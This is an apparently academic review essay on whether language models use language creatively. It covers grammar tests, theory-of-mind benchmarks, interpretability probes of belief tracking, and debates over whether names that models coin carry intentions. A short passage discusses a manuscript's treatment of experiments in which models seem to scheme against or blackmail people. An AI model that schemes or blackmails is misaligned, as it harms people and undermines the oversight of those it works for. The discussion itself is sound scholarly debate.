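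A small experiment in *Large language models have learned to use language* (Lupyan, 2025) tested whether a model can separate grammar from meaning. Lupyan asked people and GPT-5 to write sentences that were grammatical but as meaningless as possible. The human participants then rated the two sets about equally meaningless and couldn't reliably tell which sentences the model had written. The sentences included "Let velvet measure tomorrow with raisins" and "Burpy trees monkey in mountain poodle".

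Lupyan calls this experiment informal, and it tests the opposite of appropriateness, but it bears on Carchidi's claim that models can't tell an unlikely sentence from an ungrammatical one. This is one reason Carchidi doubts that models have more than a weak kind of unboundedness. Futrell and Mahowald explain that the two are easy to confuse because an ungrammatical sentence can be more probable than a grammatical one if its words are more common. For example, GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹, which is about 64 times the probability it gives "The ancient crustaceans expired" (about 2⁻⁵⁵).

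Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing sentences that differ in one word. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that has learned how English verbs agree should give "are" a higher probability than "is", even though "cabinet" is singular and closer to the verb. GPT-2 gives the right form the higher probability in all but a few such cases, which is good evidence that even an old model has formal competence.

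Several of Carchidi's other reasons concern how models learn. For example, their learning is less constrained than a person's, and they can learn "impossible" languages, whose rules no child would naturally acquire. Julie Kallini and Christopher Potts reply in their commentary that several studies have found models learn possible languages more efficiently than impossible ones, though they note that one study from 2026 had more mixed results. These differences are evidence that models don't learn as people do, but someone who learned English in a strange way could still express thoughts in it, so they aren't evidence that models' sentences express nothing.

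Carchidi's strong kind of unboundedness is also not a separate condition. He describes it as using language as an uncaused instrument of thought and self-expression, so anything that fails the test of stimulus control fails this one too. It would be clearer to say that language models meet the condition of unboundedness, and to ask separately whether they have thoughts to express.

### Appropriate for whom?

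Carchidi's argument about appropriateness starts from how developers train chatbots. A model that has only learned to predict text is bad at conversation, so developers have people judge its answers and train it to produce the kind those people prefer. Carchidi concludes that a chatbot's replies are appropriate only in the sense that they serve this purpose, while human speech has no fixed purpose.

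Lupyan's preliminary tests suggest that such training may add less than Carchidi supposes. Models that had only learned to predict text struggled to write meaningless sentences on request. They could do so after further training on even a small set of examples, none of which involved judging grammar. The further training may therefore have helped them use something they had already learned.

People also learn from others what is appropriate, and much of what they say serves a purpose that somebody else has set. A woman in a call centre answers when the phone rings, follows company policy and loses her job if customers dislike her answers. Few people would deny that she uses language creatively when she finds a new way to calm an angry caller. A defender of Carchidi can reply that she also talks to her friends after work about whatever she likes. She does, but then the difference between her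 and a language model is again her freedom to choose her own purposes, rather than how appropriate her words are.

*‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’* generalises the argument. It claims that a language model can only function, by producing output useful to people, or malfunction, by pursuing something they didn't want. It applies this even to experiments in which models seem to scheme or to blackmail people, on the grounds that the experimenters' set-up produced the behaviour.

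No behaviour could count against this claim. If an agent left its task to write a good poem for a lonely user, we would say it was functioning if the user was pleased and malfunctioning if not. We could describe the call-centre worker in the same way.

The manuscript applies the same reasoning to mathematics. In 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to the manuscript, the disproof is still only functionally appropriate, and would be even if the model knew it was correct. The argument is therefore about freedom and not about understanding. The disproof also does well by Cordemoy's standard, since it gave mathematicians a new idea about a problem they were already thinking about. But it fails his other requirement if the model's signs depend too closely on its own state.

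### The first viable scientific models?

*Large language models illuminate the mechanistic underpinnings of the creative aspect* (2026) rejects Chomsky's view that creative language use is a mystery. It calls language models "the first viable scientific models" of creative language use, on the grounds that they speak fluently, say things that fit the situation and suggest concrete mechanisms for doing so. It is one of 25 commentaries that *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published in July 2026 on Futrell and Mahowald's article, which argues that language models can inform linguistics without replacing it.

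Chatbots now reply sensibly every day to whatever people say to them, which Descartes said no machine could do. *Beyond the limitations of any imaginable mechanism* (2023) takes its title from Chomsky's summary of Descartes' view that human creativity exceeds what any mechanism could do. A mechanism can now at least produce fluent and fitting replies. Anyone who keeps Descartes' test must therefore either accept that chatbots have minds or add a requirement, such as freedom from stimulus control.

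It is less clear that language models explain how people speak. Resnik (2026) assesses them at the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels: the task a system performs, the steps it takes and the physical parts that carry them out. He thinks that language models clearly don't match people in their physical parts, that there is little reason to think they take the same steps, and that even comparing the tasks is problematic. He regards them as good tools, but not as models of the mind. Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025) go further in *Large language models are not about natural language* and call them useless for linguistics.

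In their reply to the commentaries, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) argue that several of the disagreements share a mistaken idea about language models, which they call the "String Statistics Strawman". They have a point against Bolhuis and colleagues, because a machine that learns grammar from text is evidence about what can be learned from text, whether or not children learn in the same way. But Resnik's objection still applies to creative use. Even if a language model shows that some mechanism can produce fitting speech, people may use a different one.

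A different objection concerns people's ability to create new languages. In their commentary, *Beyond the data gap*, Annika McDermott-Hinman and Roman Feiman point out that deaf children in Nicaragua added structure that the signing around them didn't have. The second cohort, but not the first, used the position of signs in space to show that the signs referred to the same thing. Language models, by contrast, learn to reproduce the statistical patterns of their training text. Simple neural networks have invented basic codes with combinable parts when they had to cooperate in games, but McDermott-Hinman and Feiman are unsure whether language models could create anything as rich as the system that even one deaf child makes up.

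A researcher could test this by training a model only on something like the sparse gestures that a deaf child sees at home, then training a second model on the first model's output. If structure built up from one model to the next, as it did between the Nicaraguan cohorts, it would be hard to say that the models were only repeating patterns in human writing.

Lupyan thinks many linguists are asking the wrong thing of language models. One group of critics faulted ChatGPT for failing to draw the correct tree diagram for the sentence "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John". Lupyan replies that his five-year-old can't draw one either and is still a highly competent speaker. "What counts is use!" he writes, meaning getting things done with other people, including working out their mental states from what they say. By his standard, unlike Chomsky's, a model that can't work out people's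 mental states hasn't fully learned to use language.

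## Whether language models attribute beliefs and intentions to others

Researchers can test part of Lupyan's standard by measuring how well a model works out what people believe and intend. This ability is usually called machine theory of mind, though the phrase comes from work that had little to do with language. In *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues at DeepMind trained a neural network to predict what simple simulated agents would do on a small grid. Some agents could see only nearby squares. If the object such an agent wanted moved while out of sight, the network predicted that the agent would still head for the object's old location, which is also the right answer about Maxi and his chocolate.

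That network was trained on many similar agents. A language model learns mainly from text, so if it can predict where Maxi will look, it probably learned to do so from people's writing. But people have also written a great deal about Maxi, including the right answer, so the model may just be reproducing that answer.

### The dispute over GPT-4

Michal Kosinski tested language models on forty new false-belief tasks. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote them by hand so that models couldn't have memorised them. GPT-4 solved 75 per cent, about as many as six-year-old children. Kosinski concluded that either theory of mind had emerged in language models without anyone intending it, or the classic tests don't measure theory of mind in people.

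One test of whether language models attribute beliefs to others describes a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before and can't see inside, so when she reads the label, she will believe that the bag contains chocolate. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so Sam could see the popcorn and the label shouldn't fool her. Yet models that had solved the original version still answered that she would believe the bag was full of chocolate.

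A model could produce both results without using information about what Sam can see. Stories about misleading labels usually end with somebody being misled, so a model that had learned this pattern would be right about the opaque bag and wrong about the transparent one.

James Strachan and colleagues (2024) then compared GPT-4 with people on a wider set of tests. GPT-4 did as well as people or better on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. They also tried alterations like Ullman's on people, who found the altered tasks harder than the originals. The models' scores fell much further than people's, but Ullman's critics could now say that the altered tasks weren't as trivial as they looked.

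### What newer models can do

Newer models do well on the simple stories, so researchers now use harder ones. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent models on questions about nested beliefs, from first order ("Where does Amy think the cake is?") to fifth order.

You and colleagues argue that earlier tests of nested beliefs were much easier than they seemed. A fourth-order question might ask where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. If all four watched the cake move and saw each other watching, the answer is just where the cake went. The researchers therefore counted how many separate events a reader needs to work out the beliefs in each question. In Hi-ToM, a well-known test, only 3 of the 120 fourth-order questions needed four events. For 85 per cent of the 120, the right answer was also the answer to a simpler question or the object's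 real location. In 2024 Winnie Street and colleagues reported that GPT-4 beat adults on sixth-order inferences, but You and colleagues found that no statement in that test depended on more than three separate events.

In their own test, every belief in the chain depends on a different event. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly when it had to reply at once.

| Order of the question | GPT-6 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
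|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 92.0 | 69.5 | 72.5 | 60.0 |
| Second | 62.0 | 33.0 | 34.5 | 49.0 |
| Third | 58.5 | 42.5 | 41.0 | 32.5 |
| Fourth | 32.5 | 16.0 | 17.0 | 14.5 |
| Fifth | 36.0 | 21.5 | 16.0 | 14.0 |

Models do much better if they can work through a problem before answering, which raised their average fourth-order score from 20.0 to 60.5 per cent.

People found the questions hard too. In a small pilot with three of the stories, they answered 33.3 per cent of all the questions correctly and 6.7 per cent of the fourth-order ones. But they weren't allowed to reread the stories, while the models had the whole text, so the comparison is unfair to people.

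The second-order scores matter most for creative language, because a modest Gricean account requires at most second-order attribution from Ann. These scores are unimpressive, but the stories involve far more comings and goings than a remark about a teapot, and the questions are about beliefs rather than intentions. A model could therefore do badly on them and still understand Ed.

Part of the difficulty seems to be following the chain of who knows what about whom. You et al. also had the models write down who had seen what, and who knew that they had seen it, and then used an ordinary program to find the answers. On written stories, the average fourth-order score was 70.3 per cent with this method, against 39.3 per cent when the models reasoned step by step and answered themselves.

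Games require a player to act on a guess about the opponent. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used a 150-round game between an employee and an employer. In each round, the employee chose whether to work or shirk while the employer chose whether to inspect. The employee did best by predicting the employer's choice. The employer was a program that also took account of how the employee was likely to react.

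GPT-5, a model from August 2025, scored about as well as the 67 people who played. In a version of rock-paper-scissors with three increasingly sophisticated opponents, it scored higher than people against all three. As the opponents became more sophisticated, GPT-5 did better and people did slightly worse.

Sohail and colleagues tested several mathematical models of how the players made their choices. In the employee's game, the model that best fitted the choices of both people and GPT-5 assumes that players consider how their own choices will affect the employer. This is evidence that GPT-5 did more than repeat choices that had been rewarded before, but it isn't conclusive, because the fitted model didn't reproduce how often GPT-5 switched between working and shirking. The opponents were also programs that followed fixed rules, and a player could learn to predict such programs without attributing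 beliefs to them.

### Right answers and human ways of reaching them

Part of the dispute over GPT-4 was about what "having" a theory of mind means. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) describes attribution as a function that takes someone's actions and returns the mental states behind them. People use a function *f*, and a model uses a function *f′*. By one standard, matching behaviour, the model has a theory of mind if *f′* gives the same answers as *f*. By another, matching computation, it has one only if *f′* works the same way as *f*.

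A system can give the right responses without having the ability they seem to show. A lookup table could give the right product for every pair of numbers anyone tried, but nobody would say it had learned to multiply as people do. Psychologists use the mirror test to find out whether animals recognise their own reflections. An engineer could program a robot to pass it by raising its arm to its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot, but the robot wouldn't recognise anything.

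Hu and colleagues think most evidence for theory of mind in models concerns the first standard, while most evidence against it concerns the second. Kosinski and Ullman could therefore both be right. Hu and colleagues prefer the second standard because nobody could list all the behaviour that theory of mind makes possible.

But the second standard requires more than attributing beliefs, because *f* includes people's mistakes. *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2026) describes an experiment by Birch and Bloom in which adults who knew where an object really was overestimated the chance that a mistaken person would look there. A model without this bias wouldn't match the human computation, but it could still attribute beliefs, perhaps in a way quite unlike ours, as long as its predictions depended on a representation of what the other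 person believes.

### What an altered test can show

If a model solves the task with the opaque bag but fails with the transparent one, its method doesn't work in general. The failure doesn't show what went wrong, however. The model may have ignored Sam's point of view, or it may have understood that people believe what they see but failed to work out that Sam can see through transparent plastic. Hu and colleagues point out that the latter mistake is about physics rather than minds.

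The wording of a written task can also give a misleading clue that a puppet show would not. One altered task describes a hard drive whose label "confusingly" says it contains video. An engineer's boss tells her to ignore the label, so she shouldn't be confused. But a reader who sees the word "confusingly" may expect someone to be confused and look for a false belief where there isn't one.

A model may also pass a test without attributing beliefs to anyone. In an example from Hu and colleagues, Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model that predicts Anne will look in the kitchen may only have learned that forks are usually in kitchens. Once an altered task is public, companies can train their models on it. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend testing models that anyone can download, which stay the same after researchers publish the test.

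An altered test is therefore most useful with a control that tests the suspected difficulty separately. If a model correctly answers that Sam sees popcorn through the plastic but still predicts that she will believe the label, a misunderstanding of transparent plastic can't explain the error.

Statistical patterns in text may explain some correct answers. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), Sean Trott and colleagues tested 41 models that anyone can download. According to a summary in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), larger models were more sensitive to what a story implies about a character's knowledge, but the statistics of language didn't fully account for how people answer. People therefore seem to also use something else, and it is harder to say whether the largest models do.

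### Looking for beliefs inside the models

A language model turns each word into a long list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates them in a series of layers before it produces the next word. Researchers can train a simple program, called a probe, to tell from the activations whether a character in a story has a false belief. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model's answer changes.

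Jamali and colleagues (2023) decoded information about true and false beliefs from models' activations, but Hu and colleagues mention no attempt to change it. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used probes to decode information about beliefs and also changed the activations. Most of the attention heads they examined, which are small components of the model, carried no usable information about what the main character believed, but some did. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that pushing the activations in the directions the probes had found changed how well the models did on theory-of-mind tasks, including tasks the probes hadn't been trained on.

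Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, changed activations to find out how models reach their answers. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. When someone asks what Carla believes is in the cup, the model should answer "coffee". Prakash and colleagues proposed that it does so in steps:

1. While reading, the model labels each character, object and drink as first or second, and attaches Carla's label and the cup's label to the word "coffee".
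2. When it reaches the question, it uses those labels to find out which drink it needs, and gets the answer "the second".
3. It then looks back for the second drink and retrieves the word "coffee".

To test this, they took activations from another story, in which the answer was the first drink, tea, and copied them into the original run. When they copied activations from the last layers, the model output "tea", as it would if those activations held the finished answer. But when they copied activations from somewhat earlier layers, it output "beer", the first drink in the original story. The activations at that stage seem to hold the instruction "fetch the first drink", as the proposal predicts. It is hard to see how a model that just matched the story to a familiar pattern would produce this result.

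Other stories varied in whether one character could see what the other did. Copying the activations for "Bob can observe Carla" into a story where he couldn't see her changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the drink he would have seen. So the model's answer depends on an internal representation of who can see whom. The main experiments used 80 stories that the models already answered correctly, so the results explain only the models' successes.

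Steele and colleagues decoded and changed activations using passages such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." Their evidence suggests that the model stores a colour in one place and, when asked about the cup, uses a separate switch to select Anna's colour or the real one. When they copied the belief switch from a sentence about a different object in a different colour, the model gave Anna's colour in answer to a question that it would normally answer with the real one. This happened every time, and the model never gave the colour from the other sentence. When they removed the belief switch from one model, its accuracy on questions about beliefs fell from 96 per cent to zero.

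They also found that a probe at the colour word could perfectly classify whether the word belonged to Anna's belief or to reality. But changing the part of the activations that controlled the colour there affected answers about belief and answers about reality alike. The distinction could therefore be decoded at the colour word without determining the answer, and a researcher who had used only a probe would have looked for it in the wrong place.

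Other studies have changed models more crudely. *Mechanist* (2026), which presents an AI system for finding mechanisms of this kind, reports that switching off a single attention head cut accuracy on attributed beliefs from 86 to 34 per cent, with little effect on the model's general ability to predict text. In *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, Chulo and Joshi (2025) shifted the activations of a small model and raised its accuracy on belief questions from 32.5 to 46.7 per cent. They attribute the improvement to emotional processing, because probes for perceiving and valuing emotions responded more strongly afterwards. But that explanation rests on decoding, and to test it they would have to change the emotional activity on its own.

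You et al. studied the mistakes of two models that anyone can download by preventing each from using one paragraph of the story at a time. Some of the wrong answers would have been correct for a simpler question. For most of these, the paragraph that most affected the model's answer was the one that settled the simpler question. So in those cases the models had followed the chain of beliefs part of the way rather than answering at random.

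### Beliefs or just labelled information?

The studies by Prakash and by Steele are the best evidence that some language models distinguish what a character believes from what is true, and answer accordingly. In Butterfill's terms, this goes beyond theory of mind ability, because the answers depend on the model's internal representation of what the character believes.

A model may still not represent a belief as a belief. Steele and colleagues say that their companion paper found the same arrangement for things that are true only in a picture, in a story or at another time. A model might therefore handle "Anna thinks the cup is blue" just as it handles "in the painting the cup is blue". People can do one of these tasks without being able to do the other. The Nicaraguan homesigners all knew what an old photograph would show, but they failed both false-belief tasks.

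Unlike a painting, a belief affects what someone does. If Anna thinks the blue cup is hers, she will pick it up. Steele and colleagues didn't test predictions of this kind, and Prakash and colleagues mostly asked directly what a character believes. A better experiment would be to change the activations for Anna's belief and then ask the model which cup she will reach for. If the predicted action changed to match the new belief, and changing the colour of a cup in a painting had no such effect, it would be much harder to say that the model was only tracking labelled information.

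These experiments also require access to a model's activations, which companies don't usually give outsiders. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 may not work the same way.

### Irony, metaphor and hints

Test designers often treat figurative language as a test of theory of mind. *CogToM* (2026), a large collection of tests for language models, includes seven tasks on non-literal language. Griceans and their critics disagree about whether understanding irony always requires working out the speaker's intention. If it does, a good score shows that a model can work out intentions, but the score can't resolve the disagreement.

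Models have improved a great deal on these tasks. In two 2023 studies cited by Hu and colleagues, models handled much non-literal language well but struggled with humour, irony and other language that depends on mental states or on breaking social expectations. A year later, GPT-4 scored higher than people on irony in Strachan's comparison.

Hu and colleagues see an opportunity here. If a model understood implied meaning but failed tests of theory of mind, that would count against the view that theory of mind is strictly necessary for understanding implied meaning. It would put the model close to the top right cell of the two-by-two table. The difficulty is that many test items can be solved without any theory of mind, by people as well as models:

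- **Irony.** Someone says "What lovely weather" in a downpour. A reader can apply the rule that praise for something bad is usually mockery.
- **Metaphor.** Someone calls a lawyer a shark. The phrase is so common that a reader may simply know what it means, and can otherwise choose a trait of sharks that suits a lawyer.
- **Hints.** A guest says "It's cold in here" beside an open window. People so often say this to get a window closed that past experience is enough.

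In each case, everything the reader needs is in the words and the surroundings. In Happé's example of a fallen dancer, the reader also needs to know what the speaker saw. A man who saw the fall and calls her a swan is probably mocking her, but one who had his back to the stage probably means it as praise. The words and the fall are the same, so a reader who relies on them alone will get one of the two wrong.

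Lombardi and Lenci (2025), in *Doing Things with Words*, tested whether GPT-4o-mini takes characters' beliefs into account when interpreting what they say. In one story, a woman asks "Can you open the window?" when the handle is broken. If she doesn't know it's broken, she is asking the listener to open the window. If they both know, and each knows that the other does, she is more likely to be asking whether the window will still open. The researchers varied what each character knew across 200 simulations and had the model choose what the listener would do. It often chose actions that didn't fit the characters' beliefs.

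That model was small and was tested in November 2024, and newer ones may do better. The design also has the weakness that a model could choose the right action in several of the versions without working out what the speaker meant. In those versions, a listener who knows that the handle is broken should say so however he understands the question.

### A worked pair

A better test would use a new word and make the right interpretation depend only on what the speaker knows. Consider this story.

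Priya and Tom work with a man called Gus. Gus fell asleep in front of a client on Monday and spilled coffee on another on Tuesday. Priya was at both meetings. She knows Tom was at only one of them, and nobody has told him about the other. On Wednesday Priya is leaving to meet a client when Tom says, "Try not to gus this one."

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Tom was at the meeting | Tom was on holiday |
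| Tuesday | Tom was on holiday | Tom was at the meeting |
| What Tom means | Don't fall asleep | Don't spill coffee |

The two incidents are equally suitable as warnings, and Tom's words don't indicate which one he means. A reader who always chooses the more recent or more memorable incident will get only one version right. A reader who guesses will get both right only a quarter of the time. So a model should get credit only for answering both versions correctly, and the test should use many such pairs, with the order of the incidents reversed in half of them.

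The Rational Speech Act model, which Hu and colleagues discuss, offers a way to describe what a successful reader does. It treats a listener as estimating how probable each meaning is, given the words:

P(meaning | words) ∝ P(words | meaning) × P(meaning)

In version A, Tom has never heard about the coffee, so the probability that he means spilling coffee is close to zero, however vividly Priya remembers it. In version B, the same is true of falling asleep. The formula gives the right answers only if the listener bases the probabilities on what Tom knows rather than on what she knows.

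A model might still answer correctly by following the rule "choose the incident that the speaker attended". An experimenter could test for this by varying how Tom found out, for instance by having him miss a meeting but overhear someone describing it in the lift. If the model still answered correctly across these variations, it would in some form be tracking what Tom knows.

The experimenter could add a third version to test whether the model attributes a false belief, which success on the first two wouldn't show. In this version, the client knocks over her own coffee, but Tom, watching from the doorway, thinks Gus threw it at her. "Try not to gus this one" now means "don't throw coffee at the client". Gus never did this, so the model has to work out what Tom wrongly concluded to understand the sentence.

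Success on all three versions would be strong evidence that a model uses a speaker's knowledge and beliefs to interpret a new word. It would be weaker evidence that the model recognises a communicative intention in Grice's full sense, because the model can succeed without working out whether Tom wants Priya to recognise what he is trying to do.

### Using beliefs without being asked

Hu and colleagues observe that language models have often needed a prompt or a specially designed procedure before they took mental states into account. A question like "What does Tom mean?" prompts a model to think about Tom. People get no such instruction in conversation and seem not to need one. They will even describe triangles moving around a screen as chasing or hiding from each other.

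Some older studies found that language models were better at answering questions about beliefs than at using the answers. In a 2023 study by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-4 could track what characters believed but had trouble working out what someone should do as a result. In *SimpleToM* (2024), Yuling Gu and colleagues reported a similar gap between inferring mental states and applying those inferences.

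The employee's game measures such a gap more directly. Without special instructions, GPT-4.1 chose to work in only about 5 per cent of rounds and scored far below people. When Sohail and colleagues instructed it to predict the employer's choice before making its own, it did about as well as people. It could evidently predict the employer well enough to help, but didn't do so until instructed. GPT-5 matched people without the instruction, but it reasons before answering by default, and that reasoning may serve much the same purpose as the instruction.

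That suggests that newer models have narrowed the gap, at least in a game where players clearly need to predict their opponent. In a conversation about Wednesday's meeting, the need to consider what the other person is thinking is less obvious. Researchers could adapt the worked pair by having the model play Priya and reply to Tom. "Don't worry, I slept for nine hours" would suit version A, and "I'll leave my cup outside" would suit version B. A fitting reply would be evidence that the model had taken into account what Tom knew without being asked about it.

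The speaker's side of innovative use is just as important, and it is also easy to test. Suppose Priya and a chatbot have been joking about Gus all morning and have used the verb "gus" a dozen times. Priya then asks the chatbot to write a note about Friday's client meeting to Leila, who joined the company on Thursday. The chatbot has access to the whole conversation, so "gus" is now a likely word for it to use. If the note tells Leila not to gus the meeting without explaining the word, the chatbot has spoken as Ed would from memory alone. If the note leaves the word out, or tells her about the coffee first, the chatbot has done what Ed does when a stranger joins the conversation.

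## Whether creative output shows that a language model has beliefs, intentions or understanding

Suppose that a chatbot coins the verb "to gus" itself, jokes about it with Priya all morning, and explains the word when it writes to Leila. If a colleague did this, nobody would doubt that he meant something by the verb and wanted Leila to understand it. It is tempting to draw the same conclusion about the chatbot, by the following argument:

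1. Only something with communicative intentions can use language creatively.
2. Language models use language creatively.
3. Therefore, language models have communicative intentions.

If the conclusion is true, models also have beliefs, since nobody can intend to inform Leila of something without believing anything about her.

One can deny that models produce creative language in the relevant sense, deny that creative language requires intentions, or accept that models have intentions. The argument works only if "creative" has the same sense in both premises. Models are plainly productive, but a theorist can explain productivity without mentioning intentions. The creative aspect of language use may well require intentions, but Carchidi denies that models' use of language has this aspect. The argument is strongest for innovative use, since models do seem to coin words that people understand,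 and Griceans make a serious case that coining words requires intentions.

### Do models only pass on other people's meaning?

One way to deny that language models are creative is to compare them to libraries, which pass on what people have written without adding anything. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) call this view bibliotechnism in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, where they defend it and then raise a problem for it.

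Their defence relies on a distinction between basic and derivative meaning. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet, and its meaning is basic because the biographer has beliefs, desires and intentions. The same word on a photocopy of the page also refers to him, but only because the biographer's word did, so its meaning is derivative. The copied word would still refer to him if the page had blown into a faulty photocopier and been copied by accident.

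Language models constantly produce new sentences, which a photocopier never does. To explain how a new sentence could have derivative meaning, Lederman and Mahowald imagine a program that replaces each name in a sentence with another name. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The new sentence is false, and perhaps nobody has ever thought it, but it is meaningful because its words and structure both come from human writing. A program that picks single words at random could produce the sentence about Shakespeare only by chance, and Lederman and Mahowald compare the result to sand that the wind has blown into the shape of a sentence.

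Language models are more like the program that swaps names, because whether their output makes sense depends on whether their training text does. A model trained on gibberish would presumably write gibberish. Training text that was only grammatical wouldn't be enough, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but meaningless. If this is right, a model can write any number of meaningful new sentences without having any intentions.

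### A new name for Robespierre

A model can also introduce a new name, which is a problem for bibliotechnism. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name and give true facts under that name, so that they could guess who it was. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. They took this to be Robespierre.

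Presumably nobody had ever called Robespierre "Marion Starlight". If so, the name can't have inherited its reference from earlier uses, as the name "Shakespeare" on a photocopy does. But the reference is easy to explain if GPT-4 intended the name to stand for Robespierre. That explanation also predicts that GPT-4 will say Arras if someone asks where Marion Starlight was born. In practice, nobody could work out that answer from the billions of numbers inside the model.

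Interpretationism, a view Lederman and Mahowald associate with Dennett and Davidson among others, holds that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. On this view, an apple doesn't want to fall, because we can predict what it will do much more accurately from gravity than from such a desire. A woman who buys coffee does want it, because we can predict what she will do far more simply from her desire than from the biology of her cells.

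Lederman and Mahowald conclude that new names are some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions, at least for anyone who thinks interpretationism might be true. They don't claim that models understand language or come close to human intelligence, and they point out that rabbits and spiders also have beliefs and desires.

The clues in the example don't clearly single out Robespierre, because Saint-Just and Couthon also sat on the Committee of Public Safety and died on the same day as he did. GPT-4 might have produced the name before anything in the model determined whom it referred to, and then written each clue to fit the ones before it. An experimenter could check this by stopping a model after its first clue and having it continue many times. If the continuations described several different people, the name wouldn't yet have referred to any of them.

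Another of Lederman and Mahowald's examples avoids this difficulty. A model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names one part of it, and then uses that name to describe the picture. The named part is on the page, and nobody can have named it before because it didn't exist. They expected models to be able to do this, but left it to later work to establish how reliably.

### Could the name borrow someone's intentions?

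A bibliotechnist can reply that the new name gets its reference from people in some other way. Lederman and Mahowald consider four possibilities:

- **People who rate answers during training.** Their ratings may align the model's words with human purposes. But a model without this training could probably also introduce a new name.
- **Designers.** A precise thermometer can show a temperature that nobody has ever thought about, and its reading refers to that temperature because its maker intended the numbers to show temperatures. But one team might build a model as a chatbot while another builds the same model only to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if "Marion Starlight" referred to someone in the first team's model and not in the second's.
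- **The user.** Whoever wrote the prompt may intend the name to refer to the person described. But Lederman and Mahowald think that the name would still refer to Robespierre if the prompt had come from a program that strings words together at random.
- **The reader.** A reader takes the name to refer to Robespierre. But a reader can also find a sentence in wind-blown sand.

They consider the reader the most promising of these for a bibliotechnist. Something like the case of the random prompt could happen on a network such as Moltbook, where one agent could coin a name in reply to a message that another agent, not a person, had written.

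*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* defends the appeal to designers. Its author, Samuel, imagines sharing an email account with a son of the same name. If their bank's computer sent a message to "Samuel", the name would refer to only one of them, although nobody at the bank was thinking of either. The general intentions of the bank and its customers would make this possible. Similarly, ChatGPT's designers intended it to give true answers to questions, so its sentences can be true or false.

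In the bank example, such general intentions settle which Samuel a message refers to only because the bank's records connect that message to one man's account. Likewise, the designers' wish for true answers can't make "Marion Starlight" refer to Robespierre rather than Saint-Just unless something in the model or its text connects the name to Robespierre.

If an internal state of the model makes this connection and guides everything the model then writes about Marion Starlight, that state has some of the functions that an intention has in a person. A bank record also has some of these functions, but nobody attributes intentions to it. A new name is therefore better evidence of an intention if the state that produced it also guides the model's behaviour in many other ways.

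### Meaning without prior mental states

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, gives a reason to deny that meaningful language always requires intentions. Some philosophical theories explain how mental states come to be about things, and others explain how words do. Grindrod thinks theories of mental states give little support to the idea that a model's internal states are about anything, because learning to predict missing words doesn't give those states the function of representing the world. But theories of words can set much weaker requirements for whoever produces the words.

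In one such theory, from the philosopher Gareth Evans, a name belongs to a shared practice. The people Evans called producers deal directly with the person named and keep the community's information about that person up to date, while consumers only draw on that information. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", and we all use it successfully. Grindrod argues that language models are consumers too, since they have clearly absorbed a great deal of the information that goes with names.

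Grindrod reaches a similar conclusion from Millikan's account, in which a word's meaning depends on why people have kept using it. A word's usefulness to past speakers helps explain why a language model produces it, because that usefulness shaped the patterns of use that the model learned, whereas it plays no part when an ant crawling on a beach happens to trace the word.

Evans also required speakers to intend to take part in a particular naming practice, which helps settle who they mean when several people share a name. Grindrod considers a version of Evans's theory without this requirement and suggests that the rest of the conversation might settle the reference instead. This is plausible for a name like "Tom Jones", where the next sentence often shows whether the speaker means the singer or the novel.

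Both theories rely on an existing language, so they explain less about innovative use. When GPT-4 wrote "Marion Starlight", it had no practice to join and no earlier use of the name to reproduce. Millikan makes an exception for innovative uses for much the same reason.

Grindrod also holds that models are only ever consumers, but this fits agents less well. An agent might find a recurring fault in a program, call it "the teapot bug" in its notes, and correct the notes when it examines the fault again, which looks like what a producer does. Grindrod therefore gives a good reason to deny that ordinary meaningful text requires intentions, but the exchange between a naively optimistic Ann and an Ed who speaks from memory is a better reason to deny it for new words.

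### Does the model believe what it writes?

The argument's conclusion implies that models have beliefs. A common objection is that they only predict the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution favoured people who had more surviving descendants, and as a by-product people came to form true beliefs, at least about some things. Keeping track of what is true might similarly help a model to predict text.

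A recent experiment offers a simple case for comparing accounts of belief. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave Qwen-3 models sentences to complete, such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an", because the word after it will be "accountant". The smallest models always wrote "a", but one with 14 billion parameters usually chose correctly.

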